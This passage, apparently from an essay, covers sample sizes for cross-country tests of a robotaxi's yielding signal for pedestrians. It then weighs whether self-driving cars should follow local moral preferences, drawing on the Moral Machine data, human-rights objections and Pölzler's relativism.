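√(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n) = √(0.84 / n)

For the usual 80% chance of detection, solving 0.15 = 2.8 × √(0.84 / n) gives n ≈ 293 per group, or about 1,170 people in all. Detecting a 15-point benefit within one country takes a quarter as many people. A company can use the same method to estimate sample sizes for other questions.

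| Question | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signal help by 15 points in one country? | 147 | 294 |
| Does it help 15 points more in one of two countries? | 293 | 1,172 |
| The same, for every pair among three places | 391 | 2,346 |
| Does it cause 5 points more "it will stop" mistakes in one of two countries? | 1,130 | 4,520 |
| Is its benefit the same in two countries, within 10 points? | 720 | 2,880 |

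The third row uses a stricter significance level because there are three comparisons. The fourth assumes that about 10% of people wrongly expect the car to stop. It is the most important row for safety, because five extra people in a hundred stepping in front of a moving car would be a disaster. It also needs the most participants, because a test designed to detect 15-point differences would usually miss a 5-point one.

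The last row is for a company that wants to use one signal everywhere. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so the company has to show that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. The figure assumes the true difference is zero, and the company would need even more people if it were larger.

Testing each person several times requires far fewer participants. In the three-city experiment, each participant judged three yielding cars with the light band and three without. The American and German results imply that the light band's benefit varied between individuals with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points. With that much variation, about 140 people in each country, or 280 in all, could be enough to detect a 15-point difference in benefit between the countries. However, participants learn during the session, while a tourist at a kerb gets no practice.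 The team can balance the order of the trials and analyse each person's first encounter separately, though 280 people will be too few to compare first encounters precisely.

It should also decide beforehand how to measure the benefit. A rise from 50% to 65% and a rise from 80% to 95% are both 15 points, but the odds of a correct answer grow 1.9 times in the first case and 4.75 times in the second, so an analyst could report equal or very unequal benefits from the same data. Percentage points are the better choice here because they show how many more people out of a hundred answered correctly.

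A signal that passes could then be tested on real robotaxis. The company would switch it on and off on randomly chosen days and use the cars' cameras to measure how long pedestrians hesitate. Regulators would have to agree, and pedestrians wouldn't have consented, so this makes sense only after the error rates in the headset look low.

### Should the car follow local moral preferences?

Local rules about whom to save are much more contentious than local symbols, which are a matter of convenience. The Moral Machine's country scores made such rules look technically possible.

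The main objection is based on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the same rights "without distinction of any kind" and makes everyone equal before the law. A car designed to always hit the older of two people would worsen the chances of older people as a group, and majority support for that choice would not make it more acceptable. Rule 9 of Germany's ethics code for automated driving likewise prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, though it accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

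The objection's legal force varies among the three places. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and equality, and Hong Kong has written it into local law. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

The objection is strong against sorting people by age or status but much weaker against considering how many people are at risk, as Rule 9 itself shows. Ignoring age also does not give everybody an equal chance. An 80-year-old crosses more slowly than a 20-year-old and is more likely to die if hit, so the older person is still worse off when the software treats both the same.

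A philosophical reply to the objection is that there may be no universal morality to appeal to. Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, considers a car programmed on the relativist assumption that a society's own moral beliefs determine what is right there. One argument for taking relativism seriously is that cultures disagree about morality, and it seems implausible that whole cultures are mistaken. Another comes from experiments in which many ordinary people, asked about a moral disagreement, said that both sides could be right. Pölzler argues that relativism is plausible enough for ethicists to stop ignoring it, though he doesn't claim it is true. He also lists the replies that some apparent moral disagreements come from different beliefs about facts, and that a culture can be wrong because it favors its own interests.

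Relativism gives little reason to design cars differently for these populations, even for someone who accepts it. Pölzler's car would need evidence of what most people in a society believe. All the countries that the Moral Machine ranked lean the same way on number, age and status, so a car that followed the majority in a simple choice between young and old would do the same in Phoenix and Wuhan. It would behave differently only where preferences compete, for example one child against two pensioners, or where a country is close to evenly split, as the mainland may be between passengers and pedestrians. The data are least reliable in these two cases. The car would favour executives over homeless people everywhere, and a relativist has to accept that or explain why this majority doesn't count.

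Designing cars around local moral beliefs is harder when people travel. If a car in Phoenix hits a visitor from Hong Kong, it isn't clear whose beliefs should have governed it. In the version of relativism that Pölzler discusses, a moral judgement is true or false relative to the society of the person who makes it. The visitor's family and an Arizona jury could then disagree about the crash and both be right. That doesn't help a programmer, who has to choose one rule beforehand. If cars followed local beliefs, one driving from Hong Kong to Shenzhen might have to change how much weight it gives to an elderly person's life when it crosses the border.

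Minorities within a country have a similar complaint. Attitudes to driverless cars vary more within countries than between them. Older people, who have the most to lose from a preference for sparing the young, made up few of the Moral Machine's visitors.

Cars already adapt to local values in one acceptable way, by obeying local traffic law. A legislature can decide how fast a car may pass a school or how much room it must leave a cyclist, and these rules apply to visitors and residents alike. They also concern everyday risk, on which Krügel and Uhl found broad agreement across eight countries. In August 2026 China's legislature published a draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law with nine articles on autonomous cars and took public comments for a month, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Ordinary people in China have far less power over the law than voters in Arizona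 do, but they could at least read the draft and object to it, which they couldn't do with an average of strangers' online responses.
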